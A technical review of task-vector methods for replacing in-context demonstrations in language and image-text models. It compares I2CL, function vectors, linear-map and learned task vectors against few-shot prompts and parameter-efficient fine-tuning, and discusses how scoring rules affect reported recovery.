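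The vectors lose accuracy but save time. On Llama 3.1 8B, a query took 0.224 seconds with the demonstrations in the prompt and 0.023 seconds with the linear map, about the same as with the zero-shot prompt. Storing the demonstrations' activations between queries would make the few-shot prompt faster but would take memory.

A smaller test on numerical prediction gave a different ranking. Llama 3.1 8B received 30 pairs, each a list of six numbers and an output, and had to predict the output for a new list. When the output was a weighted sum of the six numbers, the mean squared error was 3.97 for the few-shot prompt, 5.13 for the linear map, 5.23 for the function vector and 5.97 for the mean-activation task vector. The function vector moved from last place to second, behind the linear map.

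These errors are too large to rank the methods. The six numbers and their weights came from a standard normal distribution, so the expected square of the output is 6, which is about the error a model would have if it always answered 0. For the second task, a small neural network with random weights, always answering 0 should give an error of about 3. Every method did worse than that, including the few-shot prompt at 3.33.

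### Why I2CL fell from near-parity to 12%

I2CL recovered 93% of the few-shot gain on Llama 2 7B in its own paper, but only 14% on the same model in this benchmark. The main reason is that the benchmark left out the step in which I2CL fits its scalars. The researchers wanted to compare methods without gradient-based training, so they used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ throughout. They call these the default coefficients, but in Li and colleagues' method they are the starting values for the fitting. At those values, every layer adds a tenth of its stored average to the model's own output, without rescaling that output.

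I2CL needs fewer labels than the function vector, the mean-activation task vector or the state vector, so the need for labels is not a good reason to skip fitting its scalars. Li and colleagues fit the scalars to the demonstrations alone, although the benchmark paper says that I2CL trains them on a labelled validation set.

An appendix reports results for I2CL with fitted scalars. Two of the printed averages don't match the task scores beside them, so the fractions below use averages recalculated from those scores. The correction matters most for Qwen3 8B, where it raises the fraction from 15% to 27%.

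| Model | I2CL, not fitted | I2CL, fitted | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 108% | 69% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5% | 89% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 27% | 61% |
| All five | 12% | 61% | 72% |

On Llama 2 7B, an outside benchmark confirms the original I2CL result. Over the same eight tasks, the recovery is 100% in Li and colleagues' figures and 108% in the benchmark. The subjectivity task inflates both percentages. In the benchmark, fitted I2CL scored 81.6% on this task and the few-shot prompt scored 54.5%. Without this task, the benchmark's recovery is 86%.

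On the three newer models, fitted I2CL recovers less than half of the gain, partly because it sometimes fails completely. On hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.1% with fitted I2CL, compared with 60.6% with the zero-shot prompt. The 50.1% score barely varied between runs, and a model would get that score by always choosing the same one of the two labels. Li and colleagues used one learning rate and one noise level for every model, and these may not suit newer ones. Woo and colleagues also found low recovery on recent models (9% to 52%). However, Li and colleagues reported near-parity on Llama 3 8B, and nobody has explained the difference.

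Repeating a method can change its score even when no part of it is switched off. For the mean-activation task vector on Llama 2 7B, recovery on the eight tasks is 53% by Li and colleagues' figures and 35% in the benchmark. Both used the same model, datasets and prompt templates, but Li and colleagues used five demonstrations per class, while the benchmark used up to 30 in total. They also drew different examples for choosing the layer. A ten-point gap between two methods in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

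### Which answers count as correct

The scoring rule can change a recovery fraction even more. A classification test can take the most probable of the permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative", as the model's answer. Or it can take the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary, so a model that continues a review with "5" or "The" is marked wrong even if it can tell good reviews from bad.

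Suppose a model reads 100 film reviews without demonstrations. It gives the correct label a higher probability than the wrong one for 80 of them, but a label is the most probable token for only five, four of them correctly. With demonstrations, it gets 94 right under either rule. Now add a vector that makes both label words very likely but doesn't help the model to judge the reviews, so that 80 answers are correct. If only labels count, the vector recovered

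$$\frac{80-80}{94-80} = 0\%$$

and if any token counts, it recovered

$$\frac{80-4}{94-4} \approx 84\%$$

In both cases the vector conveyed to the model how to phrase its answer, which is part of what demonstrations do, but this counts as a gain only under the second rule.

The benchmark and Li and colleagues compare only the permitted labels. For a label of several tokens, the benchmark uses the probability of the first. Yang and colleagues don't state their rule in describing the learned task vector, but their results suggest they compared the whole vocabulary. Their vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, had 0.00% accuracy on film reviews. If they had compared only "positive" and "negative", the model would have had to prefer the wrong label for every review.

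The same vector scored 46% on RTE, which shares SNLI's labels "true" and "false". Guessing between the two labels would score about the same. It seems that the vector mostly transferred which words to answer with, and that this alone was enough for that score under the scoring rule.

Tasks such as antonyms and capitals don't have a short list of labels, so a vector gains accuracy both by indicating the kind of word to produce and by helping to find the right one. This may be why the function vector recovered 54% on Llama 2 7B in the state vector paper's 12 word tasks but only 7% in the benchmark. This explanation would fit Tikhonov and colleagues' finding that task vectors convey the format of an answer better than its content. Differences in the tasks and the number of heads could also explain part of the gap.

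The two scales can be compared on one task, SST-2 film reviews. Limiting answers to the labels can never lower accuracy, because a correct label that beats every other token also beats the other labels. Yang and colleagues' accuracies are therefore lower bounds on what their vectors would score in the benchmark. Their vector trained for the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.89% on SST-2. On the same model and dataset, the benchmark gives 86.80% for the zero-shot prompt and 94.20% for the few-shot prompt, so the vector recovers at least 82% of the few-shot gain, compared with 44% for the linear map. This estimate is rough, because the prompts and test samples differ between the papers and the few-shot gain is only seven points, but it suggests that the trained vector's advantage isn't just a product of the scoring rule.

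### Comparing predictions instead of accuracy

The developers of the linear map argue that accuracy is an indirect way to judge a task vector. A vector is supposed to replace the demonstrations, so the model should make the same predictions with the vector as with the few-shot prompt. They measure how far the predictions differ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over queries:

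$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{c} P_{\text{few}}(c \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{few}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vec}}(c \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $c$ runs over the labels, $P_{\text{few}}$ is the model's prediction with the few-shot prompt and $P_{\text{vec}}$ is its prediction with the vector. If the few-shot prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the vector gives it 0.6, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. If the vector gives it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76, and if the two predictions are the same, it is 0. Computing the divergence doesn't require labels for the test queries.

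The researchers also proved a bound that links the divergence to hidden states:

$$d \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{few}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{vec}} \rVert^2}$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The label scores are the final hidden state multiplied by the output matrix, so two nearby states have nearby scores. $C_1$ is the most that the matrix can stretch a difference.
2. Log-probabilities change smoothly with the scores, and $C_2$ limits how fast.
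3. The KL divergence is a weighted average of differences in log-probability, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Averaging over queries gives the square root.

This justifies fitting the linear map by least squares, since bringing the hidden states together must eventually bring the predictions together. But not every reduction in hidden-state error necessarily improves accuracy. The constant shift, for example, reduced that error on the queries used to fit it but lowered accuracy by eight points.

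To test the divergence measure, the researchers drew 20 sets of 30 demonstrations for each of four datasets and two models, built vectors with four existing methods, and compared divergence with accuracy. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy throughout, and most correlation coefficients were above 0.6 in absolute value. The linear map had the lowest divergence on all eight benchmark tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, as expected, since it was designed to reduce divergence. It averaged 0.147, compared with 0.694 for the constant shift.

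Each correlation is for a single method, so it shows that the method works better on the draws where it imitates the prompt well, but not that the measure ranks different methods correctly. The choice of datasets also helped, because on Llama 3.1 8B the four datasets are the ones where the few-shot prompt is most accurate (87% to 98%). Imitating predictions that are nearly always right will mostly produce right answers.

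When the few-shot prompt is often wrong, a vector can do better on this measure by copying the prompt's mistakes. On subjectivity with Llama 2 7B, for example, the prompt scored 54.5%, and a vector with zero divergence would make the same predictions and get the same score. Fitted I2CL scored 81.6%, so its predictions must have differed from the prompt's on at least 27% of the queries, which increases its divergence. The linear map scored 50.3%.

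The answer can also change even when the divergence is small. If the prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 and the vector gives it 0.49, the divergence is under 0.001, but the answer changes. Divergence still helps test whether a vector holds what the demonstrations contributed, because two methods with the same accuracy can be wrong about different queries. Accuracy on labelled examples is the better guide for choosing a method.

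### The published results side by side

The next table lists the main recovery fractions. The rows for the eight classification tasks come from the benchmark, and "30 + 32" means 30 demonstrations plus 32 more labelled examples. The in-context vector's row comes from Li and colleagues, who tuned the vector's strength by hand for each task. The rows for word tasks come from the state vector paper.

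| Method | What is fitted or chosen | Labels needed per task | Models and tasks | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Heads, layer | 30 + 32 | Five models, 8 classification tasks | 3–17% |
| Function vector | Heads, layer | Demonstrations and held-out examples | Llama 2 7B, 12 word tasks | 54% |
| In-context vector | Strength | 5 per class, plus examples for tuning | Llama 2 7B, 9 classification tasks | 35% |
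| Mean-activation task vector | Layer | 30 + 32 | Five models, 8 classification tasks | 35–43% |
| State vector, averaged | Number of layers | 30 + 32 | Five models, 8 classification tasks | 36–50% |
| State vector, with momentum | Number of layers | 10, plus held-out examples | Llama 2 7B, 12 word tasks | 92% |
| I2CL, fitted | Four scalars per layer | 30 | Five models, 8 classification tasks | 27–108% |
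| Linear-map task vector | One matrix | 30, plus 256 unlabelled queries | Five models, 8 classification tasks | 61–85% |
| Learned task vector | Every entry of the vector | Up to several hundred | Llama 3 70B, 7 mixed tasks | 95% |
| Learned task vector | Every entry of the vector | Up to several hundred | Llama 3.1 8B, 7 mixed tasks | Just over 100% |

The learned task vector's rows probably allow any token as an answer, so they aren't on the same scale as the classification rows above them. The weighted-head task vector is missing because its tests had no few-shot baseline with correct labels.

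*Steering off Course* (2025), an independent evaluation, tested two early methods, task vectors and function vectors, on a range of models and measured their accuracy as a fraction of a five-shot prompt's. With the best settings for each combination of model and task, task vectors passed the paper's four increasing thresholds on 69%, 54%, 35% and 16% of combinations. So even with the best layer for each combination, they come close to the prompt's accuracy on some and fall far short on many others. An average over a few favourable tasks hides this variation.

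*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. With the best layer and strength for each task, the vectors raised accuracy over the zero-shot prompt by an average of 25 to 41 points, depending on the model. On past tense, they reached 82% to 98%, whereas Todd and colleagues' function vector reached 19.7% on GPT-J. Newer models and a tuned strength probably both contributed to the higher accuracy. Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with zero-shot accuracy (0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that function vectors mainly work where the model can already do some of the task.

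All of these results come from open models with at most 72 billion weights, most of them with 7 to 13 billion. The methods need to read and change a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow. Among the models tested, there is little sign that the methods recover less of the few-shot gain on larger ones. With ten demonstrations on most tasks, the linear map recovered 71% of the gain on Qwen2.5 72B and 68% on Qwen2.5 7B.

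## Whether a trained vector differs from small-scale fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues train their simplest learned task vector on labelled queries, without showing the model any demonstrations. They regard it as the most effective task vector available, because poor demonstrations and noisy activations can't degrade it. A sceptic would call it a very small fine-tune that shows what training on several hundred labels can achieve and doesn't involve in-context learning.

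Yang and colleagues partly invite the reading that a trained vector is small-scale fine-tuning, since they also recommend it as a method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* treats task vectors and fine-tuning as separate lines of research, and describes task vectors as the "training-free alternative" to fine-tuning on a few examples. By that definition, a trained vector isn't a task vector. The distinction determines whether the vector's accuracy measures how much of a prompt's effect one vector can hold or how well a model can learn a task from labels.

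### Four ways to fine-tune with few parameters

Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021, puts one or more invented tokens in front of the query. Gradient descent adjusts each invented token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, while the embeddings of real tokens stay fixed. In Llama 2 7B, each invented token adds 4,096 trainable numbers, the same as one learned task vector.

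Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) also adds artificial tokens before the input, but it trains their keys and values directly. An attention head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to sum the earlier tokens' values. In Llama 2 7B, each added token requires training 8,192 numbers per layer, or 262,144 across all 32 layers.

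LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains $8{,}192\,r$ numbers. With rank 8 on two matrices per layer, it trains about 4.2 million numbers across the whole model.

IA3 multiplies each activation entry by its own trained number, which starts at 1, so it can amplify some entries and suppress others. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), who developed it, claim in their paper's title that few-shot fine-tuning is better and cheaper than in-context learning. The $\beta$ scalars of I2CL apply the same idea much more coarsely, with one number for a layer's whole attention or MLP output.

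### How a trained prefix relates to an added vector

Suppose a head's output at the current token is $\mathbf{a}$. Prefix tuning adds one invented token with key $\mathbf{k}_p$ and value $\mathbf{v}_p$. Attention weights sum to one, so if the invented token takes a share $c_p$, the real tokens' weights all shrink by the factor $1-c_p$. The new output is

$$\mathbf{a}' = (1-c_p)\,\mathbf{a} + c_p\,W_O\mathbf{v}_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{e^{s_p}}{e^{s_p}+\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

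where $s_p$ is the score from comparing the token's attention query with $\mathbf{k}_p$, and the $s_i$ are the scores of the real tokens. The vector $W_O\mathbf{v}_p$ is the same for every input. Its weight $c_p$ isn't, because all the scores depend on the text.

For example, let $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $W_O\mathbf{v}_p = (0, 10)$. The output is $(0.9, 1)$ for a query with $c_p = 0.1$ and $(0.7, 3)$ for a query with $c_p = 0.3$, so the same prefix shifts the second query's output three times as far from $\mathbf{a}$.

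If $c_p$ had one value $c$ for all queries, the head would add the constant vector $c\,W_O\mathbf{v}_p$ and multiply its own output by $1-c$. I2CL's injection has the same form. If $c$ is small and $\mathbf{v}_p$ is large, the rescaling is negligible and only the constant vector remains. A prefix whose attention weight doesn't vary therefore acts as a vector injected at every token of the query.

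Prompt tuning follows the same equation, except that the model computes each layer's key and value from the learned token, so they aren't free parameters. The other methods can also be written as shifts.

| Method | Shift it adds to an output | What the shift depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned task vector | $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ | Nothing |
| Prefix tuning, one invented token, one head | $c_p\,(W_O\mathbf{v}_p - \mathbf{a})$ | Attention weight and the head's own output |
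| LoRA, rank one | $(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$ | The matrix's input $\mathbf{x}$ |
| IA3 | $(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{1})\odot\mathbf{o}$ | The output $\mathbf{o}$ itself |

Here $\mathbf{r}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Rank-one LoRA and a learned task vector both add a fixed direction, but the amount depends on the input only in LoRA. Many neural networks already add a fixed vector, called a bias, in each layer, and training only the biases is a legitimate way to fine-tune a model.

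A trained vector does have the same form as a small fine-tune, since it adds a constant to a hidden state. But so does a mean-activation task vector, which is taken directly from few-shot runs. Whether a vector is a task representation or a fine-tune therefore depends on how its values were obtained, not on its form.

### Film reviews with one trained layer

Yang and colleagues compared their vector with prefix tuning and LoRA on SST-2 film reviews, using Llama 3.1 8B and similar numbers of parameters. Prefix tuning used two virtual tokens in the first layer, which have 4,096 parameters because this model shares each key and value among four heads. LoRA applied a rank-one update to the first layer's output projection. The learned task vector acted on the last token at the first layer.

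| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 4,096 | 85.67% | 0.026 s |
| LoRA | 8,192 | 91.63% | 0.032 s |
| Learned task vector | 4,096 | 92.89% | 0.024 s |

The accuracies correspond to 747 correct answers for prefix tuning, 799 for LoRA and 810 for the vector, out of the 872 reviews in the SST-2 validation set. The vector's lead of 11 reviews over LoRA could easily be chance, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison. Its lead of 63 reviews over prefix tuning is too large to attribute to chance.

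Confining the baselines to one layer hurts them, prefix tuning most of all. Prefix tuning's advantage over a fixed vector is that its attention weight $c_p$ can vary with the input. In the first layer no attention has happened yet, so the last token (the colon after "Sentiment") contains no information about the review, and its attention query is the same for every review apart from the effect of position. The weight $c_p$ can still vary with the individual words that compete for attention, but not with the meaning of the sentence. The experiment therefore removes most of what prefix tuning can do and leaves something close to a constant vector, applied to every token through one layer's heads.

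The comparison fairly tests which method makes best use of about 4,000 parameters in the first layer, on one two-way task. But LoRA users normally train every layer, with many times more parameters, so the result is weak evidence of whether the vector would match LoRA in ordinary use.

### Nine tasks with a few labels each

Li and colleagues trained prompt tuning, LoRA and IA3 on the same demonstrations that I2CL used, normally five per class, and tested them on Llama 2 7B. The last column leaves out the task of telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj), because including it made I2CL appear to recover more of the few-shot gain.

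| Method | Trained numbers | Nine tasks | Without Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0 | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 4,100 | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| LoRA | 4,194,300 | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| IA3 | 262,140 | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| I2CL | 128 | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Few-shot prompt | 0 | 76.4% | 79.3% |

(The paper prints 54.94% for prompt tuning, but its nine scores average 53.83%.)

I2CL, LoRA and IA3 perform about equally well. Li and colleagues describe LoRA and IA3 as on par with I2CL. Excluding the Subj task, I2CL and IA3 are a quarter of a point apart, and IA3 is ahead on four of the nine tasks. LoRA's results varied a lot depending on which demonstrations were drawn, with a standard deviation of 16 points on the emotions in dialogue task.

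Prompt tuning did worse than no training, but this baseline was probably faulty. The researchers chose its learning rate by a search on SST-2, yet it scored 56.2% there, against 83.0% for the zero-shot prompt. Their description also doesn't match their parameter count. They describe one trainable token at every layer, which would need at least 131,072 numbers, but the 4,096 they report is only enough for a single token at the input. On GPT-J the same method averaged 66.1%, well above the zero-shot 61.4% and only two points below the few-shot prompt and I2CL, so training 4,096 numbers on a handful of labels is evidently possible in some models.

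All the trained methods here used the same labels, so this is the fairest of the comparisons in that respect. The tuning was less even, because Li and colleagues developed I2CL's settings, including the noise level, over many experiments but used a single learning rate of 0.001 for both LoRA and IA3.

I2CL trains only 128 numbers, but that count understates its size because it also stores 262,144 activations per task, the same as the count reported for IA3. (IA3's true count was probably higher, since 262,144 covers two vectors per layer and the researchers describe applying it in three places.) I2CL differs from fine-tuning in that it copies nearly all of its numbers from the model's activations on the demonstrations and fits only 128 to the labels, whereas LoRA has to fit 4.2 million numbers to ten film reviews.

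### Fine-tuning that imitates the prompt

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses a different fine-tuning target. It trains LoRA and prompt tuning on Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the final hidden states that the model reaches with a few-shot prompt. The linear-map task vector minimises the same error with a formula instead of gradient descent. The averages below cover the benchmark's eight classification tasks.

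| Demonstrations | Few-shot prompt | Linear map | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 74.9% | Below the linear map |
| 30 | 82.7% | 75.5% | Above the linear map |
| 50 | 85.0% | 77.1% | Above the linear map |

The paper shows LoRA's accuracies only in a chart. LoRA beat the linear map at 30 demonstrations, the standard setting of the paper's benchmark, though the paper summarises the result as an advantage for the linear map "in the few-shot regime". LoRA took about three times as long to train as the linear map took to fit. The fit takes 43 seconds on this model, so LoRA adds a minute or two per task.

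LoRA may gain more from extra demonstrations than the linear map because it is more flexible. The prompt it learns to imitate becomes more accurate with more demonstrations, and LoRA can change the computation inside the model, whereas the linear map can only transform the final zero-shot state.

This version of LoRA is clearly fine-tuning, yet what it learns comes from the model's own in-context learning. The linear map needs no gradient descent, but it fits 16.8 million parameters to 256 training queries. "Training-free" describes only the algorithm, not whether the result came from demonstrations.

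### The random-label test

An experiment by Li and colleagues helps to separate what I2CL gets from demonstrations and what it gets from supervised training. I2CL uses labelled examples twice, to build the context vector (the stored averages) and to fit the scalars that control how strongly each layer uses it. The researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones at each stage. Random labels in the context vector made little difference. Random labels in the fitting ruined the method. (The accuracies appear only in a chart.)

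A simple model of averaging explains the first result. Suppose the activations at the end of an example are the sum of a part that depends on the text and a part that depends on the label, $\mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{g}(y)$. The average over $N$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{f}(x_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{g}(y_i)$$

Reassigning the same labels to different texts changes neither sum, so the average records what the texts are like and which labels exist, but not which text had which label. Only activations that depend on the combination of text and label, such as those indicating that "positive" doesn't fit the review before it, could preserve the pairing.

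The results of two other changes to the demonstrations fit this account. Scrambling the word order clearly lowered accuracy, as did removing template words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The context vector seems to encode the kind of text and the form of the answer.

The pairing of texts with labels must then come from elsewhere. For film reviews, it can come from pretraining, where the model learned what "positive" means. Pretraining can't provide it in Li and colleagues' artificial task, where the labels are arbitrary, yet I2CL beat the few-shot prompt there by about 20 points. If the simple model of averaging is right, the rule came from the fitted scalars, and that part of I2CL is supervised learning.

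This only partly supports the sceptic. Training anything to predict random labels will damage it, so the collapse proves that the fitting learns from labels but not how much of the normal gain comes from fitting. The benchmark in the previous section gives a better idea of that amount, because I2CL recovered 12% of the few-shot gain with unfitted scalars and 61% with fitted ones. Some of that difference must come from finding the right strength, which any kind of fitting would do.

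Li and colleagues point out that in-context learning often works even when the demonstrations have random labels. A context vector that doesn't depend on how inputs and labels are paired may therefore be reproducing the prompt's effect faithfully.

### Counting the labels

The methods differ most in how many labelled examples they use and what they use them for. The table uses film reviews (SST-2), which appear in all three papers.

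| Method | Labelled reviews | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-activation task vector | 30 + 32 | 30 go in the prompt, 32 choose the layer |
| Linear-map task vector | 30 | Go in the prompt; the fit copies the prompt's hidden states on 256 unlabelled reviews |
| I2CL | 10 | Build the stored averages and train 128 scalars |
| LoRA and IA3, in the I2CL comparison | 10 | Train all the parameters |
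| Learned task vector | 872 | Train 4,096 numbers and decide when to stop |

The last figure follows from Yang and colleagues' rule of using as many training examples as test examples. If they split the reviews as they split the antonyms, they used about 520 for training and 350 for validation. Together, that is nearly 90 times as many labels as I2CL had.

Judging by the few comparisons at equal budgets, activations from demonstrations can probably make up for a good number of labels, and a method with enough labels can do without them. With 4 to 16 labels, Cai and colleagues found LoRA 10 points or more behind the few-shot prompt, while their dynamic vector, which starts from the model's activations on demonstrations, matched or beat the prompt. With five labels per class, I2CL and IA3 performed about equally well. With several hundred, Yang and colleagues' vector matched the prompt without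 using any activations from it.

Subj shows most clearly that training on labels adds something the prompt lacks. On Llama 2 7B, the few-shot prompt scored 52.6%, while LoRA reached 70.5% and I2CL 73.8% from the same ten sentences. In-context learning had failed on this task, so LoRA and I2CL couldn't have recovered what they learned from it.

On this evidence, a learned task vector is a small fine-tune that hasn't been shown to be connected to in-context learning, though it may be. Yang and colleagues trained on 240 antonym pairs and tested on 400 others, so the vector can't have stored the test answers and must rely on an ability the model already had. Demonstrations in a prompt may rely on the same ability.

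### Experiments that would decide it

The most obvious experiment is to train the vector, LoRA, IA3 and I2CL on exactly the 8, 16 or 32 examples that go into the prompt, and plot accuracy against the number of labels. If the vector needed hundreds of labels to match what the prompt does with eight, we could learn little about in-context learning from its reported accuracy. Poor accuracy with eight labels wouldn't prove that no vector can match the prompt, though, because gradient descent on so few examples might fail to find it.

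The more informative experiment keeps the vector and changes its target. Instead of true labels, it would learn the few-shot prompt's own predictions on unlabelled queries, by minimising

$$-\sum_{c} P_{\text{few}}(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x, \boldsymbol{\theta})$$

averaged over queries $x$, where $c$ runs over the possible answers. The only true labels involved would be those in the prompt. If a vector trained this way at an early or middle layer matched the prompt's accuracy, one fixed vector could hold what the demonstrations contribute, and the extracted vectors would fall short because of how researchers extract them. If it fell well short while a vector trained on true labels succeeded, the labels would have supplied the difference.

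Subj would be a good test case because the prompt's answers often disagree with the true labels there. A vector that imitates the prompt should stay near 53% accuracy on Llama 2 7B, while one trained on true labels should rise well above it. On tasks where the prompt does well, one could compare the queries that each vector gets wrong, since a vector that holds the prompt's information should repeat the prompt's mistakes.

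The published work comes close to this experiment but does not include it. Yang and colleagues trained fixed vectors on true labels. The linear-map study trained LoRA on the few-shot prompt's hidden states. It also fitted a constant vector to those states, but only at the last layer, where a constant can do no more than shift the balance between labels.

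## Whether task vectors can hold more demonstrations than the context window

A task vector has the same size whether it comes from ten demonstrations or ten thousand, so one could build it from far more demonstrations than fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. This is useful only if averaging over many short prompts gives the model what one very long prompt would. Most of the research concerns models that take images as well as text, because images fill the window fastest.

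### The cost of a demonstration

Qwen-VL, an open image-and-text model with 7 billion weights, has a context window of 8,192 tokens and turns every image into 256 tokens. If a question and its answer take another 30 tokens, each demonstration uses 286, so the window holds 28 images with their text. One of those has to be the query, which leaves 27 demonstrations. A text demonstration such as "Japan → Tokyo" takes about five tokens, so more than 1,500 would fit.

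Memory can run out before the context window is full. Storing the demonstrations' keys and values between queries takes 262,144 numbers per token in a model the size of Llama 2 7B, or about half a megabyte. One image demonstration then takes 150 megabytes, and 400 of them take 60 gigabytes and have 14 times as many tokens as the window holds. Newer models that share keys and values among attention heads need less memory. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen-VL could run with at most 25 demonstrations on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes.

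Text models met this limit earlier. In *Where and What Matters* (2025), Ma, Gou and colleagues write that GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens and that early experiments typically used fewer than 100 demonstrations. Later work, including Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-shot in-context learning* (2024), used more than 1,000 and found steady improvements on language tasks. Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 2,000 demonstrations with images and found substantial gains in classification and in answering questions about pictures.

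Long windows have therefore removed much of the hard limit. A window of a million tokens would hold about 3,500 of the image demonstrations counted above. But the model still has to store and attend to all those tokens for each query, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that long-window models make poor use of very long prompts. The image-and-text models in the experiments below all have windows of 8,192 tokens, so the results apply more to small open models than to current commercial ones.

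### Multimodal task vectors

Huang and colleagues build a multimodal task vector in three steps.

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with four randomly chosen demonstrations and a query. Record every attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. The average draws on 400 demonstrations, though the model never sees more than four at once.
2. Choose the heads. Take 100 further labelled examples in the format of the test, for instance questions without demonstrations. For each one, draw 32 random sets of heads, replace the outputs of those heads with their averages, and measure the loss on the correct answer's first token. REINFORCE, the method that also selects segments for the dynamic vector, then makes the heads that lowered the loss more likely.
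3. For a new query, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages. The prompt needs no demonstrations, which leaves the window free for other uses.

The first two steps are separate because the averages come from few-shot prompts, and a head that is useful there may not be the right place to intervene when the prompt contains only a question. Trying 32 sets of heads per example makes each update less noisy than in the dynamic vector, which tries one pattern at a time. Each head here is either on or off, whereas the methods for text models give heads trained weights.

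They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. OK-VQA contains questions that require both a picture and outside knowledge to answer. The table gives accuracy without demonstrations, with eight in the prompt, and with the vector.

| Model | VizWiz, none | VizWiz, eight | VizWiz, vector | OK-VQA, none | OK-VQA, eight | OK-VQA, vector |
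|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Idefics2 | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| MANTIS | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The vector beats the eight-shot prompt in every row, by a lot on VizWiz but by less than a point on OK-VQA for three of the four models. However, eight demonstrations is a weak baseline for a vector made from 400. On Qwen-VL, prompts with more demonstrations kept improving on VizWiz, reaching 46.9% with 16 and 49.8% with 25. The 25-demonstration prompt, which just fits on the graphics card, does better than the vector in the table.

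In the other tests, the model had to say which of two flower or bird species a picture shows, given one example picture of each. The researchers used the vector alongside these two examples. It raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. The other three models, which already scored between 82% and 89%, gained one to six points. The researchers built the vector from 30% of the species and tested it on the rest, so it can't have stored what the test species look like. It must have helped the model compare the pictures or answer in the right form. Qwen-VL's accuracy without the vector was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with either explanation.

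The method takes little time and memory to run. On VILA, 100 VizWiz queries took 1.9 minutes with the vector, 3.1 minutes with eight demonstrations and 1.1 minutes with none. Peak memory was 19.8 gigabytes, between the eight-shot prompt (19.0) and the 16-shot prompt (20.6). Memory peaks while the model builds the vector, and using the vector afterwards takes about as much memory as a prompt without demonstrations.

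### Choosing heads by their response to context

Ma and colleagues object that averaging blurs the task, and that the random search for heads selects different heads on different runs, including some that have little effect. For their sensitivity-aware task vector, they choose where to inject and what to inject separately.

To decide where, they run the same query with and without demonstrations and measure how much each head's output changes:

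$$\bar{\Delta}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert a^{(t)}_{\ell j,\,\text{few}} - a^{(t)}_{\ell j,\,\text{zero}}\right\rVert$$

Here $a^{(t)}_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ for the $t$-th query, and the two versions are computed with and without demonstrations. They keep the 64 heads with the largest average change. Plots of these changes looked much the same with 100 and with 500 samples but differed between models and between datasets. The measure doesn't divide by the usual size of a head's output, so it favours heads whose outputs are large. A head's output may also change a lot because of something irrelevant, such as the presence of extra pictures.

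The method groups each head's few-shot outputs into 16 clusters and keeps the centres as candidates for injection. If a head's output is (2, 0) on half of the prompts and (−2, 0) on the other half, the average is (0, 0), which no prompt produced, but the cluster centres preserve both outputs. REINFORCE then learns which candidate to use at each head. It draws one candidate per head, injects all 64, and raises the probability of draws that give a lower loss than usual on labelled examples. After training, each head uses its most probable candidate for every query.

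The main comparison covers VizWiz, OK-VQA and three two-way classification datasets (flowers, birds and textures). The averages in the table are recalculated from the scores on these five datasets, because several of the paper's printed averages are off by 0.8 points.

| Method | Qwen-VL | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| No added demonstrations | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Four demonstrations in the prompt | 52.6% | 70.6% |
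| I2CL | 57.2% | 57.3% |
| Multimodal task vector | 68.1% | 73.6% |
| Sensitivity-aware task vector | 72.9% | 76.8% |

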